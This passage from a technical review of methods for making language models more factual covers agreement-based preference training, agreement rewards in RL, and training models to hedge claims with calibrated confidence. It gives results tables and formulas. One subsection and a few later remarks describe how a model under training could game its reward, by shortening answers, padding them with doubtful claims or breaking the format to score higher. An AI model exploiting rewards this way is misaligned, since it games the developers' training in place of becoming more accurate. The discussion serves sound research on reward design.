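Their method, APEFT, adds pairs that each concern one claim:

1. ChatGPT extracts the claims from both biographies in a pair.
2. The model judges several times, at temperature 1, whether each claim is true.
3. The researchers keep only claims that the model judges correctly some of the time, which they call potentially known.
4. For each of these, a correct judgment becomes the preferred answer and an incorrect one becomes the rejected answer.
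5. They train on these pairs together with the pairs of biographies.

If "she was born in 1931" is false, and the model called it true in six samples and false in four, "false" would be the preferred answer in the training pair. Unlike a pair of biographies, this pair isolates the exact error. Building it requires a truth label for the claim, so the samples only determine which claims to train on.

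Adding 2,063 such pairs raised Llama 2's precision on both kinds of long answer with all five training algorithms tested. With Llama 3, it lowered precision on biographies with four of the algorithms and on long answers about other topics with all five. Under DPO, Llama 3's precision fell from 91.9% to 90.7% on biographies and from 72.3% to 69.5% on the other long answers. The overall improvement of 3.45% is an average over all the tests, and Llama 3's part of that gain came from short questions. For example, its accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 56.0% to 67.3%, still well below the untrained model's.

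These results are consistent with how the new pairs train the model, which is to answer "true or false?" but not to leave a claim out of a biography. The evidence that naming the wrong claim improves long answers is therefore mixed.

### Agreement that rises without accuracy

Chen and colleagues also repeated ACPO, sampling new answers from the trained Phi-3 and training it again. On biographies, the results were:

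| Phi-3 | Average agreement score | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −5.61 | 42.9 | 85.3 |
| After one round | 1.27 | 51.8 | 67.1 |
| After two rounds | 2.30 | 48.2 | 80.5 |

The first round of training raised both agreement and precision. In the second, agreement rose again but precision fell by 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, since 25 passes through the LongFact training prompts may have made the model more consistent in a way that didn't carry over to biographies.

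Length probably contributed too, because the agreement score is a sum and longer answers can score higher. The second round added about 13 claims per biography, roughly 4 true and 9 false. The model was therefore writing more sentences that its samples shared.

Even without overfitting, repeated training on agreement can raise accuracy only so far. As a simplified example, suppose a model is asked for the birth years of 100 people. For 70 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 80% of the time. For the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives that answer 40% of the time and the true year 20% of the time. At first, 62% of its answers are correct ($0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$). If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises only to 70%.

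After that, further training on agreement can't make the years more accurate, because agreement is now 100% for true and false years alike. Before training, agreement separated them perfectly, so sampling could have caught the 30 errors that every sample now repeats. This would also weaken any agreement filter that a developer applied afterwards.

### Agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning

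Reinforcement learning would provide this feedback at every training step, because it samples from the model as it changes. GRPO already generates several answers to each prompt, so software can compare each answer with the others without extra sampling.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, use agreement this way, but to reward reasoning steps instead of claims in long answers. They target facts that a model gets wrong while reasoning but right when asked separately. Such mistakes made up about two-thirds of the errors they found in Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. When a model makes this kind of mistake, its other samples will often contain the correct fact.

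Their method, SSC-GRPO, has the model in training judge whether each of the other samples supports a step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). A step's agreement score is the weighted sum of these verdicts, with a weight of 0.8 for samples that reached a correct final answer and 0.2 for the rest. If $A$ is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds or falls short of the group's average, in standard deviations, GRPO multiplies the update for each step by

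$$w = \text{clip}\bigl(1 + \text{sgn}(A)\,\lambda z,\; 0.8,\; 1.2\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the step's agreement score in standard deviations from the answer's average and $\lambda = 0.05$. In an answer with an above-average reward, a step two standard deviations above the others in agreement gets a weight of 1.1. Agreement thus changes the size of an update by at most 20%, while the correctness of the final answer decides its direction.

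On average across seven tests of mathematics and factual questions, the method scored 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than plain GRPO on three small models. The share of problems on which Qwen3 4B made the targeted error fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Each training step took 43% to 46% longer.

When the team removed both the scaling by $\lambda$ and the clipping, training collapsed, and the model scored lower than before training on three of four mathematics tests and the same on the fourth. Hu and colleagues also report that the share of consistent steps rose during training, and they treat this as a sign that hallucinations fell. ACPO's second round shows that a rise in consistency doesn't reliably mean fewer hallucinations. The rise in correct answers is stronger evidence.

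#### How a model could exploit the reward

A biography has no final answer to check, so agreement alone would determine how training changes the model. Rewarding average agreement would favour very short answers, as rewarding factual precision would. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports similar shortening with a reward based only on whether a judge found the text grounded in evidence. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The remedy was a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

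Rewarding the total instead of the average creates the opposite incentive, because the model can increase its reward by writing many claims, including doubtful ones. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore adds up correct claims and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. Rewarding agreement instead of correctness would keep both problems and add another, because a false claim would receive a higher reward as more samples repeated it. Measuring agreement against samples from a frozen copy of the original model would stop the model from increasing its reward by learning to repeat a claim, but falsehoods that the original model repeated would still receive full credit.

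FAITH, one of the methods tested in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, uses agreement less directly. It samples several answers to each training question, uses their consistency and semantic entropy to estimate whether the model knows the answer, and adds that estimate to the prompt. The training reward, which ranges from −2 to +2, also depends on the estimate. In the paper's reproduction on short questions, the reinforcement learning stage raised precision by an average of 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the original FAITH paper, and the model never declined to answer.

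On biographies, the version they trained for their common benchmark averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, down from 12.0 for the untrained model. The team attributes the drop to other parts of the training. The supervised stage used short reference answers as targets, and the reward gave full credit to any output contained in the reference answer, even a single word.

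## Training models to hedge claims in proportion to agreement

Preference training on agreement mostly teaches a model to leave doubtful claims out. Training can also teach a model to keep these claims and attach a probability to each, such as "about a 50% chance" for a claim found in half of its samples. Readers, rather than the developer, can then decide how likely a claim must be before they accept it. Someone writing a quiz and someone writing an obituary can accept different claims from the same paragraph, whereas the three-way rule for stating, hedging or omitting claims fixes one set of payoffs for everybody.

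### Summary distillation

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write such paragraphs in two stages. They call the first stage summary distillation:

1. A model turns a trivia question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is."
2. Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs in response.
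3. A stronger model merges them into one consensus paragraph and words its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appears.
4. The team fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on pairs of requests and consensus paragraphs, so that it learns to write one directly.

For the chemist, the ten samples would lead to something like this:

> I am certain that she was a chemist. I estimate an 80% chance that she was born in Gothenburg. She was probably born in 1933 (50% likely) or 1931 (30% likely). There is perhaps a 10% chance that she won a minor prize in 1968.

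The false year is still there, but at 30% and next to a better-supported year that the main answer didn't mention. The claim about the prize is true, but it gets a hedge that sounds close to a denial because only one sample mentions it. The training requests largely avoid this problem because each one, unlike a request for a biography, names the subject of the question, so almost every sample should address it.

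This stage needs no reference answers for the training questions. It does use some outside knowledge, because the team drew the samples by prompting Llama with eight example paragraphs they had checked by hand against Wikipedia.

### Rewarding paragraphs that lead to good forecasts

The hedges from stage one can only be as accurate as the agreement behind them. Stage two corrects them against known answers. Band and colleagues call a long answer linguistically calibrated if a reader who relies on it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They can therefore score the reader's forecast and don't have to score each hedge in the text. For each training question $x$ with known answer $y$:

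1. The model writes a paragraph $z$ in response to the open request.
2. A reader sees $x$ and $z$ and gives a probability $f(x,z)$ to each possible answer.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y.$$

4. Reinforcement learning makes paragraphs with high rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the stage-one model.

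The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster maximizes the expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. If answer $y$ is correct with probability $p_y$ and the reader forecasts $q_y$, the expected reward is $\sum_y p_y \log q_y$, which is largest only when $q = p$.

To see how this affects hedging, suppose that the model's preferred answer is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% of the time on hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Suppose also that each question has only two possible answers and that the paragraph gives the rest of the probability to the other one. The expected rewards are:

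| Confidence in the preferred answer | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on everything (bluffing) | −0.24 | −2.08 | −1.16 |
| 75% on everything (blanket hedging) | −0.34 | −0.78 | −0.56 |
| 95% on easy questions, 55% on hard ones | −0.20 | −0.69 | −0.44 |

Bluffing loses because the logarithm falls steeply when the reader gives the correct answer almost no probability. Blanket hedging loses because its forecasts don't help the reader tell an easy question from a hard one. They are still perfectly calibrated, since the preferred answer is right 75% of the time overall, so calibration error alone would give the second and third rows the same perfect score.

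#### Training without a human reader

Using people or a large model as the reader at every training step would be slow, so the team trained two small models to imitate a large model's reading. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. Because it judges each answer separately, the probabilities might not add up to 1, and a paragraph could gain by making several answers look likely at once. The team therefore subtracted a penalty:

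$$R = \log f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|, \quad \lambda > 1.$$

If the probabilities add up to $1+\delta$, the excess can raise the expected logarithm by at most $\log(1+\delta)$, which is less than $\delta$, while the penalty subtracts $\lambda\delta$. Inflating the total therefore never gives a net gain.

#### What the reader gains

Suppose a reader can either give an answer or say "I don't know", with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and $\beta$ for "I don't know". Answering is better when the answer's probability of being correct is above $1-\beta$. Band and colleagues prove that if the reader's top forecasts are calibrated, this threshold does at least as well on average as any other, and the reader can correctly estimate the average loss in advance. The proof covers only questions like those used to measure calibration.

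### Results with Llama 2 7B

The training questions came from TriviaQA. Other test sets were SciQ (science exam questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts) and 500 biographies, a task not in the training data. On the question sets, a large model acted as the reader and was instructed to ignore what it already knew. On biographies, Claude 2 split the text into claims, identified the confidence expressed in each and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

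The main baseline used reinforcement learning with the same trivia answers, but it rewarded paragraphs for containing the correct answer and didn't teach hedging. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by calibration error in percentage points:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rewarded for correct answers | 63.3 / 36.7 | 56.1 / 43.9 | 38.0 / 62.0 | 39.9 / 60.1 |
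| Llama 2 7B, summary distillation | 61.0 / 16.6 | 54.9 / 31.3 | 38.5 / 38.9 | 44.5 / 30.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, both stages | 64.7 / 10.8 | 56.9 / 21.3 | 38.9 / 34.2 | 46.8 / 26.6 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 78.0 / 22.0 | 66.2 / 33.8 | 62.1 / 37.9 | 71.8 / 28.2 |
| GPT-4, asked to give probabilities | 77.7 / 21.2 | 68.5 / 30.4 | 62.3 / 35.6 | 76.0 / 21.0 |

In the first and fourth rows, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 because readers fully believed paragraphs without hedges, which made the calibration error equal to the error rate. Much of the improvement over those rows therefore comes from using any hedges at all, so comparing the two stages is more informative.

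Summary distillation produced most of the reduction in calibration error but didn't make the answers to questions more accurate. The forecast reward cut the error on TriviaQA by a further 5.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Prompting Llama with eight example summaries, without fine-tuning it, gave a calibration error of 25.7 on TriviaQA, which was higher than the error after fine-tuning on the summaries.

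The most compute-intensive alternative was to sample eight paragraphs for each test question and have Claude 2 summarise them. This reached an accuracy of 63.7% with a calibration error of 11.2, about the same as one paragraph from the fully trained model. Training thus removed the need to sample several paragraphs at the time of use, at least on questions like those in the training set.

Crowdworkers also acted as readers on TriviaQA. Their forecasts had a calibration error of 11.6 with the fully trained model and 40.4 with the main baseline, at nearly equal accuracy (60.1% and 59.6%).

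#### Transfer to biographies

The hedging only partly carried over to biographies. After both stages, the model's confidence in its claims still differed from the actual rate of true claims by 27 percentage points on average. A model that gave every claim a 47% chance of being true would have had almost no calibration error. GPT-4 did better than the trained Llama when it was just asked for probabilities.

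Hedging models were also more accurate on biographies than the main baseline (46.8% versus 39.9%), which surprised the researchers. They attribute the increase to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. It therefore doesn't show that the model learned more facts about people.

The trained model made errors in its biography of Rory Byrne, the car designer from the section on scoring. It gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won several design awards, "including the prestigious Loeb Award", a prize best known for business journalism. It also split its probability between Ireland and Scotland as his birthplace, which didn't help because he was born in South Africa.

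These experiments date from 2024 and use a small 2023 model, so the accuracy figures are well out of date. Researchers have since tried hedging without reference answers, built a benchmark for hedges in long answers, and, in LoGU, trained models on claims checked against outside sources (see the next section).

### Setting the hedge from the model's own samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, kept the idea of deriving hedges from samples but dropped the stage that needs correct answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), builds its training data as follows:

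1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, a small NLI model checks how many of the other nine contradict it.
3. The answer's confidence is the share that don't.
4. A fixed table turns the confidence into a hedge.
5. Another model works the hedge into the sentence, or software adds it as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely."
6. The team fine-tunes the model on all ten hedged answers.

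Using all ten answers, not just the best-supported one, is meant to keep the model giving each answer as often as before, so that training changes only the hedges.

The table of hedges comes from research on how people interpret such words. The last column applies it to the chemist, using the ten samples from the section on scoring:

| Share of samples that don't contradict the claim | Hedge | Chemist's claims |
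|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Impossible | |
| 0.10–0.20 | Almost impossible | |
| 0.20–0.30 | Unlikely | |
| 0.30–0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | |
| 0.40–0.55 | Possible | (c) born in 1931, 0.5 |
| 0.55–0.70 | Likely | |
| 0.70–0.80 | Quite likely | |
| 0.80–0.90 | Very likely | (b) born in Gothenburg, 0.9 |
| Above 0.90 | Certain | (a) chemist, 1.0; (d) minor prize, 1.0 |

The prize goes from "perhaps a 10% chance" in the consensus paragraph to "certain", because this score counts answers that don't mention the prize as agreeing with it. That works for a true claim, but an invented award would also be labelled "certain". The problem would arise mainly in long answers, where Bouchard and colleagues found this way of scoring weaker than counting the answers that support a claim.

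#### Results on short answers

The team trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. They measured faithfulness by comparing how decisive each claim sounds, $D(a)$, with the confidence from sampling, $C(a)$:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}|D(a) - C(a)|,$$

where $A$ is the set of claims in the answer. They then averaged $F$ within each band of confidence and averaged the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect one scores 1.

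Asking the untrained models to express uncertainty raised their scores only from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.55 and 0.59. After training with hedges inside the sentence, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. The largest model scored 0.78 on PopQA, 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, so the hedging transferred to other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the test set and the style of hedge.

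An answer can score well without being helpful. On PopQA, 54% of the largest model's answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer reads, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." If a model has little idea who directed a film, "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would convey that better than a near-denial.

Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers and left long text to future work. At least 98% of the answers contained a single claim, so they skipped claim extraction when building the training data. Their results show that agreement can determine how strongly a model hedges one claim, but not that the model can hedge each of twenty claims in a biography separately.

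### Faithful hedges and factual hedges

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's doubt about a claim, measured by how much the model's sampled answers disagree. It is factual, or calibrated, if it matches how often such claims are true. Judging whether hedges are factual requires a group of claims, while a single claim is enough to judge whether its hedge is faithful.

With the samples used so far, both kinds of hedge would probably warn the reader about claim (c), that the chemist was born in 1931. But if all ten samples had given 1931, a faithful model would call the false year certain, because its samples would show no disagreement.

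To hedge this claim, the model would need to learn from checked answers that it is often wrong in such cases. Suppose that when all its samples agree on a little-known person's birth year, the year is right only 60% of the time. A factual hedge would then be "60% likely" for every such year, including the chemist's. It would be unfaithful to the model's samples but more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust the date.

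Summary distillation aims for faithful hedges, while the forecast reward pushes hedges towards being factual. Eikema and colleagues defend faithfulness as a separate goal, arguing that earlier training should make a model's answers correct, and that training for calibration adds new knowledge and may discard the model's original beliefs. They acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong.

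For a decision such as a drug dose, a reader needs factual hedges. Faithful hedges are easier to produce because they don't require reference answers, and they show a developer what the model has learned. The experiments don't show how much accuracy a reader would lose by relying on faithful hedges, because Band and colleagues scored hedges against reference answers, while Eikema and colleagues scored them against samples.

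### Do models hedge the right facts in long answers?

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of roughly 4,000 long-form questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the facts the answer must include, such as a film's director, release date and running time, so all models are tested on the same facts. In an open-ended biography, they could choose different ones. Each fact also has its own short question and a reference answer from Wikidata.

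To determine what a model knows, the team asks it each short question five times at temperature 1. A fact counts as known if at least one answer is correct. The model then writes the long answer, with an instruction to express uncertainty wherever it is unsure, and GPT-4o sorts each fact into correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main measures are:

- the share of unknown facts that the model hedges;
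- the share of hedged facts that are in fact unknown;
- the share of known facts that it states correctly;
- the share of all facts that it handles well, by stating known ones correctly or hedging unknown ones.

This test is closer to factual than to faithful hedging. If a model gave 1931 five times and the year was wrong, the fact would count as unknown and the model should hedge it, though a faithful answer would express certainty because all five answers agree. The test also treats hedging as yes or no. If the model gets a fact right once in five tries, the fact counts as known and hedging it counts as a mistake, even though a hedge in proportion to agreement would be strong.

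#### Results before training

Although the prompt asked the models to hedge unknown facts, none of the ten tested hedged more than 6% of them in long answers. GPT-4 hedged the most, at 6.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged 1.0%. The models stated 79% to 96% of known facts correctly.

The few hedges were often misplaced. In long answers, 41% of the facts that Llama 3 8B hedged were unknown to it, compared with 14% for GPT-4. The reported scores imply that about 38% of all the facts in Llama's answers and about 15% of those in GPT-4's were unknown to the model, so hedging facts at random would have produced nearly the same figures.

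#### Results after training

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to hedge, using fine-tuning followed by DPO. One version learned from short questions, another from long ones, following LoGU's approach, and a third from a mixture that was 70% long. UNCLE served only as the test. Llama 3 8B's results on long answers, in percent, were:

| Version | Unknown facts hedged | Hedged facts that were unknown | Known facts stated correctly | All facts handled well |
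|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.1 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Ten worked examples in the prompt | 12.5 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 51.5 |
| Trained on short answers | 13.4 | 48.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Trained on the mixture | 34.2 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Trained on long answers | 40.7 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 51.1 |

Training on long answers made the model hedge far more often but barely changed the share of facts it handled well. Per 100 facts, the model made about 15 more appropriate hedges and about 15 fewer correct statements. Some of the lost correct statements became hedges and others became errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing true one.

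The third row is relevant to FUT, which also trains on short answers. After training on short answers, Llama hedged 39% of unknown facts when asked about them one at a time, but only 13% in long answers. For Mistral the figures were 46% and 11%. So a method that works on single questions may not work on biographies. Training on long answers carried over to short ones, where Llama hedged 71% of unknown facts. However, these experiments used checked answers as training labels, and hedges derived from agreement might transfer differently.

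### Whether hedging words keep a stable meaning

A hedge such as "probably" is useful only if it means about the same thing each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether this holds for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They allowed for models using these words differently from people, since a reader could learn to interpret a model that consistently said "perhaps" when it was fairly sure.

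For each model, dataset and hedging phrase, the researchers averaged the model's confidence in all sentences containing the phrase. Confidence was again the share of resampled answers that didn't contradict the sentence. Sentences without a hedge formed their own group. The researchers then used the averages to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

When the averages and the sentences came from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different datasets. The confidence behind a phrase shifts with the subject, so a reader who has learned how much confidence "likely" reflects in a model's trivia answers can't assume it reflects the same amount in its medical answers.

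Different phrases also had similar average confidence, with a standard deviation within each dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean. The two Gemini 3 models had the smallest errors across datasets but also the smallest spread, at 8%. Their low errors are therefore weak evidence of careful wording, because confidence is easy to predict from any phrase when all phrases have nearly the same average.

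Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across datasets. For Qwen3 32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order every time. But when unhedged sentences were excluded, it fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models distinguished hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguished one hedge from another. Telling models in the prompt that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the phrases even more alike.

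None of these models had learned hedges from a fixed table, so training on one might still give the words stable meanings. Eikema and colleagues found some evidence that it can. When they replaced their nine hedges with another set, including "doubtful", "maybe" and "highly probable", the trained model scored 0.80 for faithfulness, versus 0.78 with the original words. But they also changed the examples in the evaluation prompt to match the new words, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary reader would interpret them the same way.

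There is less evidence about how readers interpret hedges. Liu and Cohan report no reader study, and they note that the use of hedging words varies with culture, language and context. They compared the models' confidence with how decisive each phrase sounds to people, and the gap was widest for phrases the models used when their samples agreed most. Crowdworkers who read Band and colleagues' paragraphs made well-calibrated forecasts, but many of the hedges in those paragraphs were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Percentages are therefore safer for hedging in proportion to agreement.

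## Training on claims checked against outside sources

A model trained on agreement labels can learn to state any falsehood that its samples share. Checked labels avoid this because software looks up each claim in Wikipedia or a search engine during training. The trained model then answers without looking anything up. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of label gave mixed results. Checked labels did better in tests by Tian and colleagues, but ACPO's agreement labels usually beat FactAlign's checked ones.

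Newer methods use labels from checking claims against outside sources to decide which claims to hedge, how much confidence to attach to each, and which parts of a model's reasoning to include in the answer. These are finer decisions than choosing the better of two answers. Agreement between sampled answers could replace the labels for some of these decisions.

### Turning errors into admissions of doubt

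Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to write admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born" in place of false details. The same group later built the UNCLE benchmark. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes a long answer, and GPT-4o splits it into claims.
2. GPT-4o judges each claim against passages from Wikipedia or Google.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the unsupported claims as admissions of doubt and drops the others.
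4. It joins the admissions and the supported claims into a new answer.
5. The team fine-tunes the model on the new answers, then continues with DPO.

The team limits the number of admissions so that the text stays readable. If an answer has $|C_s|$ supported claims and $|C_{ns}|$ unsupported ones, the number of claims to rewrite is

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}|C_s|,\; |C_{ns}|\right),$$

where $\alpha$, set to 0.2, is the largest share of hedges allowed. An average biography by the untrained Mistral 7B had 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. Its training version would keep the true claims, hedge about four of the false ones and leave out the other 23 or so. LoGU therefore teaches a model to omit errors more than to hedge them.

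DPO then uses three versions of each answer. For the chemist, ignoring the limit on hedges, they would look like this:

| Preference | Answer |
|---|---|
| Best | She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg and won a minor prize in 1968. I am not sure when she was born. |
| Middle | The original answer, with the false year |
| Worst | She was born in 1931. I do not know what her profession was or where she was born. |

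The worst version is included to stop the model from hedging facts it knows. In one example about a fictional king, the model hedged a correct birth year after fine-tuning but went back to stating it plainly after DPO. The accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the check. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the chemist's prize, the best version will express doubt about a true claim.

#### Two measures of accuracy

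Yang and colleagues score stated and hedged claims separately:

$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{|C_s|}{|C_s|+|C_{ns}|}, \qquad \text{uncertain accuracy} = \frac{|C_{unc}^{true}|}{|C_{unc}|}.$$

$C_{unc}$ is the set of hedged claims, and $C_{unc}^{true}$ contains those that the model was right to hedge. To identify them, the team first uses GPT-4o to filter out vague hedges, such as doubt about someone's "early life". The team then turns each remaining hedge into a short question, such as "When was she born?", and asks the model. A wrong answer means the hedge was justified.

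A model could raise its factual accuracy by hedging nearly everything, but this would lower its uncertain accuracy, because it would also hedge many facts it knows.

#### What the training gained and lost

On biographies, factual accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral 7B and from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B. The table gives Mistral's average number of claims per answer before and after training. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many true claims were lost for each false claim removed.

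| Test set | True claims | False claims | Hedges after training | True lost per false removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The biographies lost 5.4 true claims and 21.4 false ones, a good trade for almost any reader. On LongFact, where most claims were already true, the trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good. Yang and colleagues conclude that training largely preserved the information in the answers, but these counts support that conclusion only for WildHallu.

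About 81% of Mistral's hedges on biographies were justified, compared with 55% on LongFact. The LongFact result is arguably better, because hedges placed at random would have been justified far less often there. Before training, 14% of Mistral's LongFact claims were false, compared with 61% of its biography claims.

When Mistral was simply asked to express uncertainty in biographies, 77% of its hedges were justified, but its factual accuracy was only 43.6%. These hedges were often about broad topics and left the false details in place. After training, more of the hedges were about specific details, especially dates.

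Raters compared answers from the untrained model, a prompted model and two versions of LoGU, with hedge limits of 20% and 60%. They found the 20% version the most helpful, partly because its answers pointed out important gaps in the model's knowledge. The 60% version was noticeably less helpful and less fluent.

#### Why the labels must fit the model

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral's answers. After both stages, factual accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower and uncertain accuracy 2.2 to 3.4 points lower than when Llama was trained on its own answers. After fine-tuning alone, Llama's factual accuracy on biographies was 46.8%, which is lower than without this training. Hedges that suit one model's errors evidently don't suit another's well.

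Agreement labels come from the model's own samples, so they would fit in this respect. They could replace the check in step 2, and GPT-4o would then rewrite the claims that few samples support. With a cut-off of 0.5, GPT-4o would hedge both the false year and the true prize in the chemist example.

The experiments include a partial test of this idea. For each claim in Mistral's answers, the team computed the semantic entropy of the model's answers to a question about that claim, then had GPT-4 hedge the 10% of claims with the highest entropy. On biographies, 83.1% of these hedges were justified, slightly more than LoGU's 80.7%. The share was lower than LoGU's on LongFact (36.3% against 54.6%) and WildHallu (53.1% against 61.8%).

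This edit, which hedged one claim in ten, raised the factual accuracy of biographies only to 41.7%. Accuracy could have reached only about 43% even if every hedged claim were false, so the low figure is weak evidence of how well agreement identifies false claims. The test also edited finished answers, and training on hedges chosen by agreement could give different results.

### A confidence for each claim

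LoGU either hedges a claim or states it plainly, so a reader can't tell whether a stated claim only just avoided a hedge. CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A system drops the claims below a cut-off and prompts the model to turn the rest into an answer, with each claim's confidence printed beside it.

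Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The team fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 examples of such lists. A larger model adjusts the confidences to fit VeriScore's verdicts: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards lists that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. **Confidence.** The model writes four lists for each prompt. Software picks the one with the worst Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each claim's confidence and its truth (1 or 0). The larger model corrects the confidences but leaves the claims alone, and DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected list.
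3. **Accuracy.** GRPO rewards the model for writing true claims.

Training on whole biographies doesn't show the model which claim made one answer worse. The pairs in the second stage avoid this problem. Both lists contain "She was born in 1931", with a confidence of, say, 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, so only the confidence can explain the preference.

For the third stage, the reward of an answer with $N$ claims is

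$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - \epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is the cost of stating a claim, set to 0.6. A list that breaks the format or relevance rules gets −1. Software applies the reward only to the tokens that state claims, and masks those that express confidence, so that this stage interferes less with the previous one.

Because a malformed list always scores −1, breaking the format can score higher than an ordinary attempt on an obscure subject. For example, a list of ten claims of which four are true scores 4 − 6 = −2. The best response on such a subject is still a short list of safe claims.

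#### Why one reward for both goals failed

The researchers first tried to train confidence and accuracy together, by adding a Brier term to the reward:

$$r = \sum_{k}\Bigl(z_k + 1 - (z_k - p_k)^2 - \epsilon\Bigr),$$

with $p_k$ as the stated confidence. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. The researchers give two reasons. As training made more claims true, high confidence in everything became a nearly safe choice. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so the number of true claims largely determines which answer gets the higher reward.

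The reward gives only a weak signal against overconfidence. A rough calculation shows that the penalty is small compared with the effect of one claim happening to be true or false. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with an 84% chance of being true. Giving them all a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.84 lowers the expected reward by about 0.24, while a single claim turning out true instead of false raises the reward by 1.9.

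Comparing 16 answers per prompt instead of four raised the AUROC of joint training on FactBench only from 0.608 to 0.620. Training confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.602 with GRPO and 0.648 with DPO. The DPO-trained model's AUROC rose to 0.667 after the accuracy stage.

The gain is in ranking. Three of the four joint versions did slightly better than CURE on the Brier score (0.181 to 0.192, against 0.195), which the joint reward included directly. Their accuracy was also close, at 83.9% for the best of them and 84.4% for CURE.

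#### The cost per claim and the cut-off

The cost $\epsilon$ and the cut-off $\tau$ both limit doubtful claims, but the cost applies during training, while the system can apply any $\tau$ to the trained model. Under the threshold rule from the section on precision and informativeness, a cost of 0.6 suits a reader for whom a false claim does 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good. The researchers' cut-off of 0.8 suits a reader for whom that ratio is 4, provided that the confidences are calibrated.

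The researchers trained models with six penalties between 0 and 1, and varied the cut-off for each. Each penalty gives a curve of accuracy against recall, and raising the cut-off increases accuracy but lowers recall. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best curve. At a penalty of 1, a true claim earns nothing and a false one loses a point, so the model became too cautious and its recall fell. Accuracy is averaged over three test sets, while recall comes from FactRBench, so the curves don't describe a single set of answers.

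#### Better accuracy without better ranking

The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by AUROC, after each stage of training:

| After | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7 / 0.691 | 74.5 / 0.591 |
| Fine-tuning on the format | 51.5 / 0.620 | 85.1 / 0.655 |
| Rewards for format and relevance | 49.2 / 0.618 | 83.7 / 0.598 |
| Confidence training | 64.7 / 0.688 | 89.8 / 0.656 |
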